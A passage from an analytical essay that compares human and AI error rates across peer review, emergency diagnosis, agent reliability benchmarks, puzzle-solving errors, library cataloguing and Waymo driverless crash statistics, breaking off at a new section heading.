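The human figure comes from a 2008 study of 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, the researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers that journals had already accepted. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper, and they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites the study as evidence that reviewers are usually not good at spotting major flaws in trials.

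The reviewers didn't know that anyone had planted errors, and GeekWeek reports that nobody had asked them to list every error they saw. A reviewer who found a fatal flaw on the second page could recommend rejection and stop reading. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that this made the comparison of averages somewhat unfair, since a language model doesn't stop early. Rust's team also acknowledged that the design of the old study may have lowered the human score. The models also had the advantage of modern guidelines for running trials that many researchers had not yet adopted in 2008.

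The stopping rule could matter a lot. Suppose a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each of the nine major errors, independently. The chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.71⁹, or about 95%, so the reviewer would find less than a third of the errors on average but would almost always have a reason to reject the paper. The actual reviewers differed a lot (for one paper, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors), so some of them probably found none and the true figure would be lower than 95%. A review system with several reviewers can also catch more errors than one reviewer alone. If three reviewers each find 27% of the errors independently, together they find about 61%, though they would find fewer if they tended to notice the same obvious ones.

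In Firestone's terms, the 27% measures the reviewers' performance and is poor evidence that they lack the competence to find the other 73%. A journal editor might still care more about performance, because her reviewers will also be busy volunteers who stop when they have seen enough. For her, the comparison with the models is fairer than it looks, provided most papers she receives have one or two serious flaws rather than nine.

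The models' score is also incomplete, because a count of errors found doesn't include false alarms. A program that flagged every sentence in a paper would find all the planted errors. According to GeekWeek, the models reported faults in 14% to 29% of unaltered control cases. Suppose an error occurs in 50 of every 1,000 papers, and a model flags 96% of those papers but also 20% of the sound ones. It would correctly flag 48 papers and wrongly flag 190, so about one flag in five would be right.

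Some of those alarms may have been correct. The unaltered papers came from journals, including leading ones, and the models most often flagged conclusions that went further than the results. Published papers do sometimes have this flaw. Experts would need to check each alarm to count the false ones properly.

When experts did check a few such complaints in another field, the AI did badly. A widely shared post in late 2026 claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, points out that the detailed audit covered 659 papers. Most of the 50,000 papers mentioned in the post had received only a shallow check for things like plagiarism. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at several of the claimed errors in papers he knew. In the first, the AI had objected to a claim that simulations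 matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it and it wasn't an error. He examined only a few of the 872 and is an author of one of the papers in the dispute, so his findings do not give an error rate for the audit. They do show that a model's score on planted errors, where the researchers know the answers, can look much better than the same kind of model's work on papers where they don't.

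To guard against the possibility that the models had seen the 2008 papers or their answers in training, Rust's team ran a second test on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The best score was 99%. Gomenyuk (2026), in *Large language models were better than people at detecting methodological errors in clinical studies*, a Russian news report, adds that the new set contained the same 14 types of error. No human reviewers read the new papers, so the second test strengthened only the AI result. Gomenyuk also reports that two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed list of answers, without knowing who had written each review. The fixed list limits the influence of a judge's taste, but a human check of the grades would still be useful because the judges came from the same company as the winning model.

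The obvious remedy is to recruit better reviewers and pay them. King and Worthington (2026) came close to this in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They run a service at Harvard that pays academics well to review colleagues' drafts, and journal editors have praised the results. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reports that they took 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers, and used Claude Opus to write a matching review for each. GPT-5.5, used as the judge, chose the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors ranked ten pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King said he had expected the study to justify human reviewing.

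This result is harder to dismiss as the product of lazy reviewers. But the editors saw only ten pairs, and they judged the overall quality of each review. Nobody had planted errors, so the study doesn't show how many real flaws each reviewer missed or how many false ones each reported. A fluent review that covers every heading could score well and still contain a false accusation. Evidence from other journals is mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in BMJ Open in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

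Based on these studies, I think current models probably find more planted errors than a typical volunteer reviewer, even allowing for Shah's objection, because the gap is so large. We don't yet know how they compare with a careful expert asked to find every error. Rust's team could find out at modest cost by paying a few dozen experienced reviewers to read the 2026 papers with the same instructions as the models, and counting the false alarms from both.

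### Doctors who can't see the patient

Giving AI and people identical material also does not settle whether their error rates can be compared like for like. In a 2026 study of emergency-room patients, AI models and doctors proposed diagnoses from the same written records at several stages, from arrival to admission. The strongest model did better than the doctors, and its lead was largest at arrival, when the records contained the least information.

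The study meets most of the conditions for a like-for-like comparison, but emergency doctors don't normally work from records alone. They can see whether a patient is pale or struggling to breathe, press on the abdomen, and ask a further question when an answer sounds odd. The study took these abilities away only from the doctors, since the models had no way of examining a patient anyway.

Patient records reflect someone's judgement about which symptoms to write down. A nurse may have recorded a patient's chest pain and left out the pain in his knee. A model that reads good notes benefits from that judgement, and its accuracy would probably fall if it had to get the information itself from a frightened patient who doesn't know what matters.

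Suppose, with invented figures, that a model reading patient records is right in 65% of cases, doctors reading the records in 55%, and doctors who see the patient in 75%. A study that gives the doctors only the records would show the model doing better, although it would do worse than doctors in the hospital. Study conditions can also favor the doctors. A doctor in a real emergency room may be looking after a dozen patients at 3 am, with constant interruptions, while a doctor in a study can read each record in peace. If the emergency room doctors were right in only 50% of cases, the study would understate the model's advantage.

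Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the hospital wants the model to do. If it wants a second opinion based on the record after the doctor has seen the patient, the study matches the job almost exactly, and its result is strong evidence for using a model. If it wants to know whether a model could replace the doctor at the bedside, equal inputs are the wrong condition. A better test would let the doctor examine the patient and give the model only what it could obtain in practice, perhaps through a nurse or a tablet in the waiting room. The test would also need a different score, because an emergency doctor's most urgent decision is often whether the patient is in danger, and she can get that right without knowing the exact diagnosis.

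### Reporting a human baseline

Readers can only judge whether a comparison is like for like if researchers describe their human participants as carefully as they describe their models. Under STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, evaluators should say who the participants were, report their full scores with uncertainty, and describe the resources and incentives they had. Evaluators without a human baseline should explain why and say what they used instead.

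METR does fairly well by this standard. It has published its contractors' backgrounds, their instructions and the rules for averaging their times, and it has acknowledged that their incentives were weak. The main gap is how well the same people would have done with a good reason to finish, which the analyst had to guess. METR could find out by paying a bonus for success on a sample of the longer tasks. It would also need more attempts at each task, since an average of two or three noisy times gives little idea of how much people differ.

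The spread in human scores matters because some milestones refer to a particular rank among people. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, for example, uses the 90th percentile professional. In the 2008 study, the average reviewer found about 2.6 of the nine major errors in one paper, or 29%. If scores roughly followed a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 1.9, a reviewer at the 90th percentile found about five, or 56%. The weakest of Rust's 15 models, at 53%, would have easily beaten the average reviewer and roughly tied with the one at the 90th percentile.

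## Where failures fall

Anyone who delegates work needs to know which tasks are likely to go wrong, as well as how many. Schneier and Sanders argue that people's errors are fairly easy to predict because they cluster at the edge of what a person knows, while language models' errors are hard to predict because they are spread evenly. They write that a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. If they are right, nobody could draw up a list of tasks that are safe to give to a model.

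A model's errors can be scattered across questions, so that it gets easy ones wrong about as often as hard ones, or across attempts, so that it gets the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. The evidence is mostly against scatter across questions and partly supports scatter across attempts.

### Easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and BLOOM, an open scientific project. The newest dated from 2023, so the results don't cover current models. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions and reformatting information. Each question came in 15 wordings.

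The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on people's estimates of how likely the average person was to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" to make "fee" scored 18, and unscrambling "acknowledgements" scored 97.

Nearly all the models got fewer answers right as difficulty rose, but errors remained at almost every level. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% right even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and made no clear progress on easy ones.

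Zhou and colleagues also sorted answers into correct, wrong and avoided. Models tuned to follow instructions avoided far fewer questions than the untuned models and gave far more wrong answers. GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question.

Suppose an older model gets 30 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong. A newer one gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. The newer model is more accurate, but a user who believes every answer will be misled more than twice as often. The researchers suggest that training caused the change, because it usually penalised answers that hedged or looked uncertain.

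Many of the older models' avoided answers, though, were text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so they weren't necessarily a sign of caution. The tuned models' avoided answers were more likely to be statements such as "I don't know," although this varied. The older models' failures were easier to notice mostly because gibberish is easier to spot than a plausible wrong answer.

The study left out models that reason at length before answering or that use tools. In a separate document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same faults in later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because they chose the examples, the collection shows that the faults persisted but not how common they were.

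Later studies have found clearer clusters of errors. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect scores on structured exam questions. The remaining errors were mostly in questions that required Bayesian reasoning (updating a probability as evidence arrives) and in topics where the science was still changing. This looks much more like a person reaching the limits of their knowledge than like the strange errors about goats and cabbages. However, the questions were multiple choice, which leaves little room for a truly strange answer.

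*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a similar result for sorting texts into categories. The researchers had each model label the same texts with 64 different prompts. They measured the variation in labels by Gini impurity, the chance that two prompts picked at random lead to different labels. If 48 prompts lead to one label and 16 to another, the Gini impurity is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375.

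A model's labels often varied more across prompts on texts that human coders had also disagreed about. The strength and direction of this relationship differed between models, but for many of them, disagreement between human coders is a useful warning that the model's label depends on the prompt.

### Predicting and spotting a model's errors

Schneier and Sanders say that life experience teaches us where other people will go wrong. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that this experience also helps somewhat with models, since people's estimates of what the average person would fail at roughly predicted what the models failed at. To rank questions roughly by risk, a user can ask how hard most people would find each one.

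Ranking isn't enough to let users stop checking, though, because they can safely do that only on a group of questions where the model almost never fails. There was almost no such group in this study, and users had the least reason to expect the models' errors on easy questions. For example, a user who sees a model add two 50-digit numbers correctly will probably trust it to add 3,913 and 92.

The researchers also surveyed how well people check answers. Participants saw a question and a model's output, and marked the output as correct, wrong or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. On the other tasks they often accepted wrong answers, even when they could tell that the question was hard.

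This is a problem for the common plan of having a person check the model's work. But most participants were not experts, which the paper lists as a limitation, and a chemist would presumably catch more wrong answers about chemistry. The survey also tested people on models they had never used or might have used only briefly, whereas an employee who uses one model every day could learn where it tends to fail. It would be useful to measure how quickly people learn this and whether they have to relearn it when the developer releases a new model.

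### The same task five times

To find out whether errors are scattered across attempts, researchers have to run the same task repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University did this on two benchmarks with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 general-assistant questions that require browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the other 24 tasks themselves.

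Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero. Results can still vary at that setting, for example because of rounding differences when a server handles many requests at once.

They used the consistency score introduced earlier. If an airline agent approves a refund in three runs out of five and refuses it in the other two, its score on that task is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. An agent that approves it every time scores 1.

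With only five runs per task, this measure slightly overstates an agent's consistency unless the agent always or never succeeds. An agent with an exactly 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so its average score over many tasks would be 0.2.

Consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones weren't reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can find more ways to attempt a task.

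The paraphrase test measures sensitivity to wording. An older model, GPT-4o, rewrote each task's instructions in five ways that kept the meaning. The researchers then divided each agent's accuracy on the rewritten versions by its accuracy on the original. An agent that solves 60% of the original tasks and 45% of the rewritten ones scores 0.75. The score is capped at 1, so an agent that does better on the rewritten versions still scores 1.

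Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers' explanation is that an airline agent has only a few possible actions, so a slightly misread request still leads to the right one, while an agent on the open web may start a different search and go further astray with each step.

The agents coped much better with broken tools than with reworded requests. When the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or separately changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields, most models did nearly as well as before. A human assistant would probably have the opposite weakness, since someone who understands "cancel my subscription" will also understand "end my plan" but may be stuck if the booking system goes down.

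Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, which affects the result. Part of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes the same steps and uses similar resources each time, so an agent that reaches the right answer by different routes scores lower. That matters to an auditor, but it doesn't measure how often the agent is wrong. The low consistency of outcomes is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the route.

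One objection is that agents will become reliable without separate work as their accuracy improves, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at or near 100% accuracy, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks on which models are far from perfect. Their reply is convincing for hard tasks, but the objection is right for tasks on which models now make almost no errors, and there are more of these each year.

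The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

### Warnings from the model

The agents also rated their own confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, which tests Schneier and Sanders's claim that a model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Overconfidence was still severe on τ-bench, where only the newer Claude models improved, and then modestly.

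Discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence ratings separate its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Even so, most models' ratings on τ-bench were still no better than chance, and only those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modestly better, while most models showed some discrimination on GAIA.

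Schneier and Sanders are therefore nearly right about the airline tasks and wrong about the general ones. This makes a large practical difference because a company can send doubtful cases to a person only if it can identify them from the agent's ratings.

Some of the agents' apparent overconfidence came from errors in the benchmark's answer key. The agents looked better calibrated on the 26 verified airline tasks than on the full set. An agent that solves a task correctly and says so will look overconfident if the key is wrong.

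No people took these tests, so the study can't show that agents are less consistent than people. The radiologists described earlier were inconsistent too, often disagreeing with their own previous reports. A person asked to do a task five times in a row will remember what they did, so researchers have to wait for people to forget or use many similar cases. The human and AI figures therefore come from different kinds of experiment.

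### GPT-5 and the coin toss

A 50% success rate on tasks of a certain length could come from an agent that has an even chance on every task, or from one that always solves half the tasks and never the other half. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

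METR normally runs each task six times. An agent with an even chance on every task would succeed in all six runs on one task in 64, and fail in all six on another one in 64. It would have mixed results on 97% of tasks, compared with about 33% for GPT-5. If we assume that GPT-5 succeeded in half its runs on the tasks with mixed results, the two agents compare as follows:

| | Even chance on every task | GPT-5's pattern |
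| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 50% | About 50% |
| Tasks with the same result in all six runs | 3% | About 67% |
| Tasks solved at least once in six runs | 98% | About 67% |

Which agent is more useful depends on what the user can check. Someone with an automatic test for the finished work would prefer the coin-tossing agent, because she could rerun it until its work passed, whereas rerunning GPT-5 would help with only a third of the tasks. Someone who can't test the work would prefer GPT-5 if she could find out which tasks it always solves.

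Six runs can't establish that a model always succeeds. If GPT-5 had a 90% chance of succeeding at a task, it would still succeed on all six runs about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Some of the tasks in the "always" group probably have a failure rate of a few percent or more, which matters to anyone who plans to run them thousands of times. METR's breakdown is evidence that failures cluster, but it doesn't show what the "always" tasks have in common, so it isn't evidence that a user could predict where failures will occur.

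Instruction-following tests show a similar pattern. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score, reliable@10, which requires a model to succeed on all ten prompts in a set of similar ones. On instructions about the number of words in an answer, GPT-5 scored 96% on ordinary accuracy and 88% on reliable@10. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model from Alibaba, scored 83% and 40%.

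If failures were independent of the instruction, GPT-5 would succeed on all ten prompts only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰), and Qwen3-32B 16% of the time. If each model either always or never succeeded on a given instruction, its success rate on all ten prompts would be the same as on a single prompt. Both models are between these two cases, but GPT-5 is much closer to the second, which suggests that better models can be more predictable as well as more accurate, at least on simple instructions.

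A model that scores well on one run can also fail completely on another. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) describes an experiment that ran twelve models three times each to automate assessment work. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed to complete it on at least one run. A benchmark that ran each model once could easily have ranked these models among the best.

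### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

*The Hot Mess of AI (2026)* separates the two patterns with a standard statistical method that splits error into bias squared and variance. On a multiple-choice question, a model that picks the same wrong option every time has error due to bias, while one that jumps between options has error due to variance. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance.

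This is roughly the difference between a mistake and a slip in Reason's classification. A nurse who has misunderstood a dosing rule will make the same error each time the rule applies, while a nurse who grabs the wrong packet will usually grab the right one next time.

The Slow AI newsletter's summary of the research, *The Smarter AI Gets, the Less You Can Trust It*, reports that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks but less coherent on the hardest. The newsletter concludes that smarter models are less trustworthy on hard tasks.

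Incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a total error of 40, of which 10 is variance, and a large model has a total error of 10, of which 5 is variance. Incoherence is 25% for the small model and 50% for the large one, but the large model's results vary half as much and it is wrong much less often. A supervisor would find fewer of the familiar faults in the large model's work, but a larger proportion of its errors would be unexpected.

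Errors that vary between attempts are often the easiest to reduce, despite the newsletter's claim that nobody can audit randomness, because one can run the model several times and take the most common answer. If each run is independently right 80% of the time, the majority of three runs is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%, of cases. Schneier and Sanders similarly recommend asking a model the same question in slightly different ways and combining the answers, which they point out people wouldn't put up with.

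Repeating a task and comparing the answers does not correct an error that the model makes every time, so it would not help with the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 never solved. It also works only when the answers can be compared, as numbers or diagnoses can, and when a wrong attempt does no harm. If an agent refunds the wrong customer in one run out of five, it has already sent the money before anyone can compare the runs.

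### Wrong rules for the same puzzles

The studies so far counted failures without examining the wrong answers. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared wrong answers and found that people and models often make similar mistakes.

The study used ARC, a set of puzzles that test abstract reasoning. Each puzzle usually has two to five examples of a coloured grid and the grid it turns into. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. Some people coloured the rightmost shape red instead, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

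To find the rule behind each wrong answer, the researchers started with a short program that carries out the correct rule and asked a language model to suggest small edits that would lead to the wrong answer. They ran each edited program and kept only those whose output grid matched the answer the person or model had actually given, so poor suggestions did not harm the result.

On the 400 puzzles that both people and models attempted, the method reproduced 52.5% of the human errors and between 51.5% and 62.8% of the models' errors, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. If models' errors were much stranger than people's, one might expect the method to reproduce a smaller share of them.

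The reproduced errors had several things in common:

- **Simpler rules.** The programs behind the errors were shorter than the correct ones, even after the researchers allowed for their method's tendency to shorten programs. Human error programs were 19.1% shorter on these puzzles, compared with 5.2% in a control test that used correct answers.
- **Partial fits.** About 21% of the human errors came from rules that fitted some of the examples but not all. On a smaller set of puzzles that everyone got wrong at least once, the share for models was between about 20% and 40%.
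- **The wrong feature.** The most common error for both was to use the wrong property of the grid, such as a shape's position instead of how rare it was. This accounted for 45% of the human errors and 43% to 64% of the models'.

The researchers see this as satisficing, or settling for a rule that is good enough without checking it against all the evidence. When they reduced how much one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, reasoned before answering, its accuracy fell from 72% to 25%, and the rules behind its errors became simpler.

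They also trained three classifiers to tell human errors from models' errors, using counts of the operations that each edited program added or removed. They paired a human error with a model's error on the same puzzle and scored each classifier by how often it rated the model's error as the more likely of the two to come from a model. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69 overall, so the errors differed, but not by much. The results depended on the model's ability:

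| Compared with people | Accuracy on the puzzles | Classifier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low and medium reasoning | 25% and 51% | 0.68 to 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 72% | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 0.58 to 0.61 |

People got about 60% right on a single attempt. For the two model set-ups that did better than people, the classifiers were not reliably better than guessing at telling the models' errors from people's. The few clues that helped were small differences, such as models' errors more often involving extra arithmetic, like doubling a number, and people more often skipping a single drawing or recolouring step.

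This is the best evidence against the view that AI errors are alien, but it has gaps. The method could not explain about half of the errors, and any answer with no sensible rule behind it, whether from a person or a model, would fall in that half. The researchers also removed answers that were wrong in only one or two cells of a large grid, because these were often misclicks. In Reason's terms, they left out many slips and compared mistakes. That suits a study of reasoning, but workplaces have to deal with both kinds of error.

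The better models also made fewer errors, which left less data for the classifiers, and the classifiers' input was only a rough summary of each program. A better classifier with more data might detect differences that these missed. The language models that suggested and sorted the programs all came from Google's Gemini family. In a check on 148 errors of known type, the whole procedure identified the right type about 76% of the time.

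Similar errors can still fall on different puzzles. People's success rates on each puzzle correlated with a model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the rates of different model set-ups correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.82. A model was therefore only a little more likely than average to solve a puzzle that most people solved. Someone might well recognise the kind of error in a model's wrong answer, but they wouldn't have known in advance which puzzle to check.

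### Catalogue records

*Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing* (2026) supports Schneier and Sanders. Arana-Catania and Jefferies used five models, each with 12 versions of the instructions, to produce 5,220 catalogue records from scans of 87 old dissertations at the Bodleian Libraries in Oxford. They concluded that human errors are "frequently systematic", while the models' errors vary from one record to the next and are therefore harder to find and correct.

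The first example is typical. GPT-4.1 received the same title page and the same simple instructions three times, with only the format of the record changed. It gave the correct date, 1759, in two formats and 1770 in the third. One of the records also included a size of 22 cm, although the scan had no scale to measure it by. Another had links to the Library of Congress that looked right but were either wrong or fictitious.

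A cataloguer who misreads a certain style of Roman numeral will misread it every time, so once someone notices, the library can fix all the affected records together. The model's wrong date followed no such rule, so the library would have to check every record.

The comparison with people is an impression, because the researchers didn't measure human errors. They scored most of the models' records against the library's old catalogue cards, so a model that repeated a card's mistake was marked correct. The researchers know how cataloguing works and may well be right about human errors. But their models, which included GPT-5 and smaller, cheaper ones, were not the strongest available by 2026, and LeGris and colleagues found that stronger models' errors on puzzles were harder to distinguish from people's.

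The library could also use the inconsistency to find some of the errors. If it produced each record in all three formats and compared the dates, the 1770 would stand out, and a person would need to check only the records that disagreed. This might not catch the size the model invented, because nobody asked for a size and the other records might not have one to compare it with. It also wouldn't catch a date that the model misread the same way all three times.

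## Rare events and unusual inputs

Repeating a task can expose errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that appear only with unusual inputs, and an ordinary test contains few of those inputs. An average error rate gives every case the same weight, so it mainly describes the common ones.

Suppose a bank checks 100,000 payments, of which 100 are of an unusual kind. A program gets 1% of the ordinary payments and 60% of the unusual ones wrong, for a total of 1,059 errors. A clerk gets 2% of the ordinary payments and 5% of the unusual ones wrong, for a total of 2,003. The program's overall error rate is about half the clerk's, but it makes 12 times as many errors on the unusual payments. If the bank tested both on 500 payments picked at random, there is a 61% chance that the test would include no unusual payments.

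The program is brittle, meaning its accuracy falls sharply when an input is rare or worded differently. The agents in the last section that lost accuracy on reworded tasks were brittle too. Rare inputs are harder to study than reworded ones, because a researcher can reword an input in a minute but may have to wait years for enough rare events.

### The rule of three

A tester who sees no failures can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

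(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so *p* is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 100 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials with no failures. A single failure raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so a tester would then need about 4,700 trials in all to support the same claim.

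The trials must also be independent. Running 500 tasks six times each gives 3,000 results, but repeated runs of a task often end the same way, as GPT-5's did. If they always did, the 3,000 results would count as only 500 trials, and the bound would be 0.6%.

### Measuring 99% reliability

Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind METR's time horizons, says that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds more than 98% of the time, because failures are damaging and hard to spot. A 50% or 80% time horizon doesn't show which tasks meet that standard. But Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The rule of three gives the same number, since 3/300 is 1%.

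METR's original paper had only about 170 tasks. If each band covered a doubling in length, the range from one minute to 16 hours would need about ten bands of 300 tasks, or 3,000 in all. Even then, a model would have to be much better than 99% reliable to be likely to complete a band without a failure. At 99.5% reliability, its chance of completing all 300 tasks is only 22%.

The tasks would also need to be nearly free of faults, with far fewer than 1% broken, unfair or wrongly marked. Kwa points out that if 2% were faulty, every model's score could stop at 98%, making its 99% time horizon zero. In a band of 300 tasks, 2% is six tasks. Nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks had faults.

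The curve that METR has already fitted doesn't give a credible 99% horizon. Setting p(t) to 0.99 in the formula given earlier makes (t/h)^b equal to 1/99, which gives a horizon of about 35 seconds for GPT-5 and 1.6 seconds for METR's own contractors. The second figure is absurd for skilled engineers. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the easy tasks separately from the hard ones. Kwa notes that a model's 80% horizon can even fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails.

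### Crashes per mile

Researchers have compared people and AI most carefully in driving, where people cover enough miles to give good figures for human drivers. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, an Alphabet company whose driverless taxis carry passengers in several US cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. *Rise of the machines* (July 2026) is an independent study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

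The researchers had to make the crash reports for Waymo's cars and human drivers comparable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that until 2025 driverless-car companies had to report even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. People don't report around half of all crashes, or a third of those that cause injuries. Comparing the raw counts per mile would therefore include nearly all of Waymo's crashes but only about half of those involving human drivers.

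One way to correct this is to raise the human figure by an estimate of the missing crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead removed the driverless crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. They first removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. They then read the description of each remaining incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted crashes in which an airbag had inflated, but not those in which someone complained of pain and left the scene.

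Only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes, across all companies, passed this test. Waymo is the only operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Its driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. The researchers compared this rate with the rate of police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles that people drove in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, so people would have had about 200 such crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles.

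A count of 64 is small enough for chance to matter. Its 95% confidence interval is about 49 to 82, which puts the reduction between roughly 59% and 75%. The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had only just started and the sample was small, its rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

The confidence interval doesn't include mistakes in judging what a person would report, which could bias the result in either direction. Many people don't report crashes that they should report, because they don't want their insurance premiums to rise, so the human figure is probably still too low. But the companies write the descriptions of their own crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to apply a similar test to the descriptions and counted 27% of the crashes as reportable or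 possibly reportable. If that higher share were right for Waymo's driverless cars, the reduction would be about 60% instead of 68%.

### Time of day and severity

A fair comparison of human and AI crash rates has to match the hours of driving as well as the areas and years. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, used traffic data to calculate human crash rates by hour. Between midnight and 4 am, human crash rates were two to about six times the average, depending on the day and the severity of the crash. Waymo's taxis did more of their driving late at night and in dense districts than people did. People driving in the same places at the same hours would have had a crash rate 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall human rate.

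Scanlon and colleagues compared this adjusted human rate with Waymo's over 127 million miles:

| Crash severity | Waymo's rate compared with people's | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The interval is widest for the most severe crashes because there were fewest of them. For injuries of any kind and for airbag deployments, Waymo's rate was significantly lower at every time of day. For serious or fatal injuries, the difference was significant only during the hours when people drive worst, from midnight to 4 am and, on weekdays, from 8 pm to midnight.

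The adjustment is fair to Waymo, but it leaves open which people should be the baseline. The late-night human rate includes drivers who are drunk or half asleep. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis would want to include these drivers, since the taxis might replace them. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi with a sober, experienced driver would want that driver's crash rate, which is probably lower but which none of these studies measures.

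Empty cars make it harder to compare driverless and human injury rates. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car. These crashes look milder because nobody is inside to be hurt, even if the car hits things just as hard. Among the driverless crashes above a set severity, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. When Jang counted only cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Empty cars do spare people injuries, but that part of the benefit doesn't come from better driving.

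Tows can also be a misleading measure of crash severity. In 791 of the crashes Jang examined, only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Jang attributes this to companies recovering any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Counting every tow as a sign of a severe crash made reversing crashes appear to be about ten times as large a share of severe crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

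### Different kinds of crash

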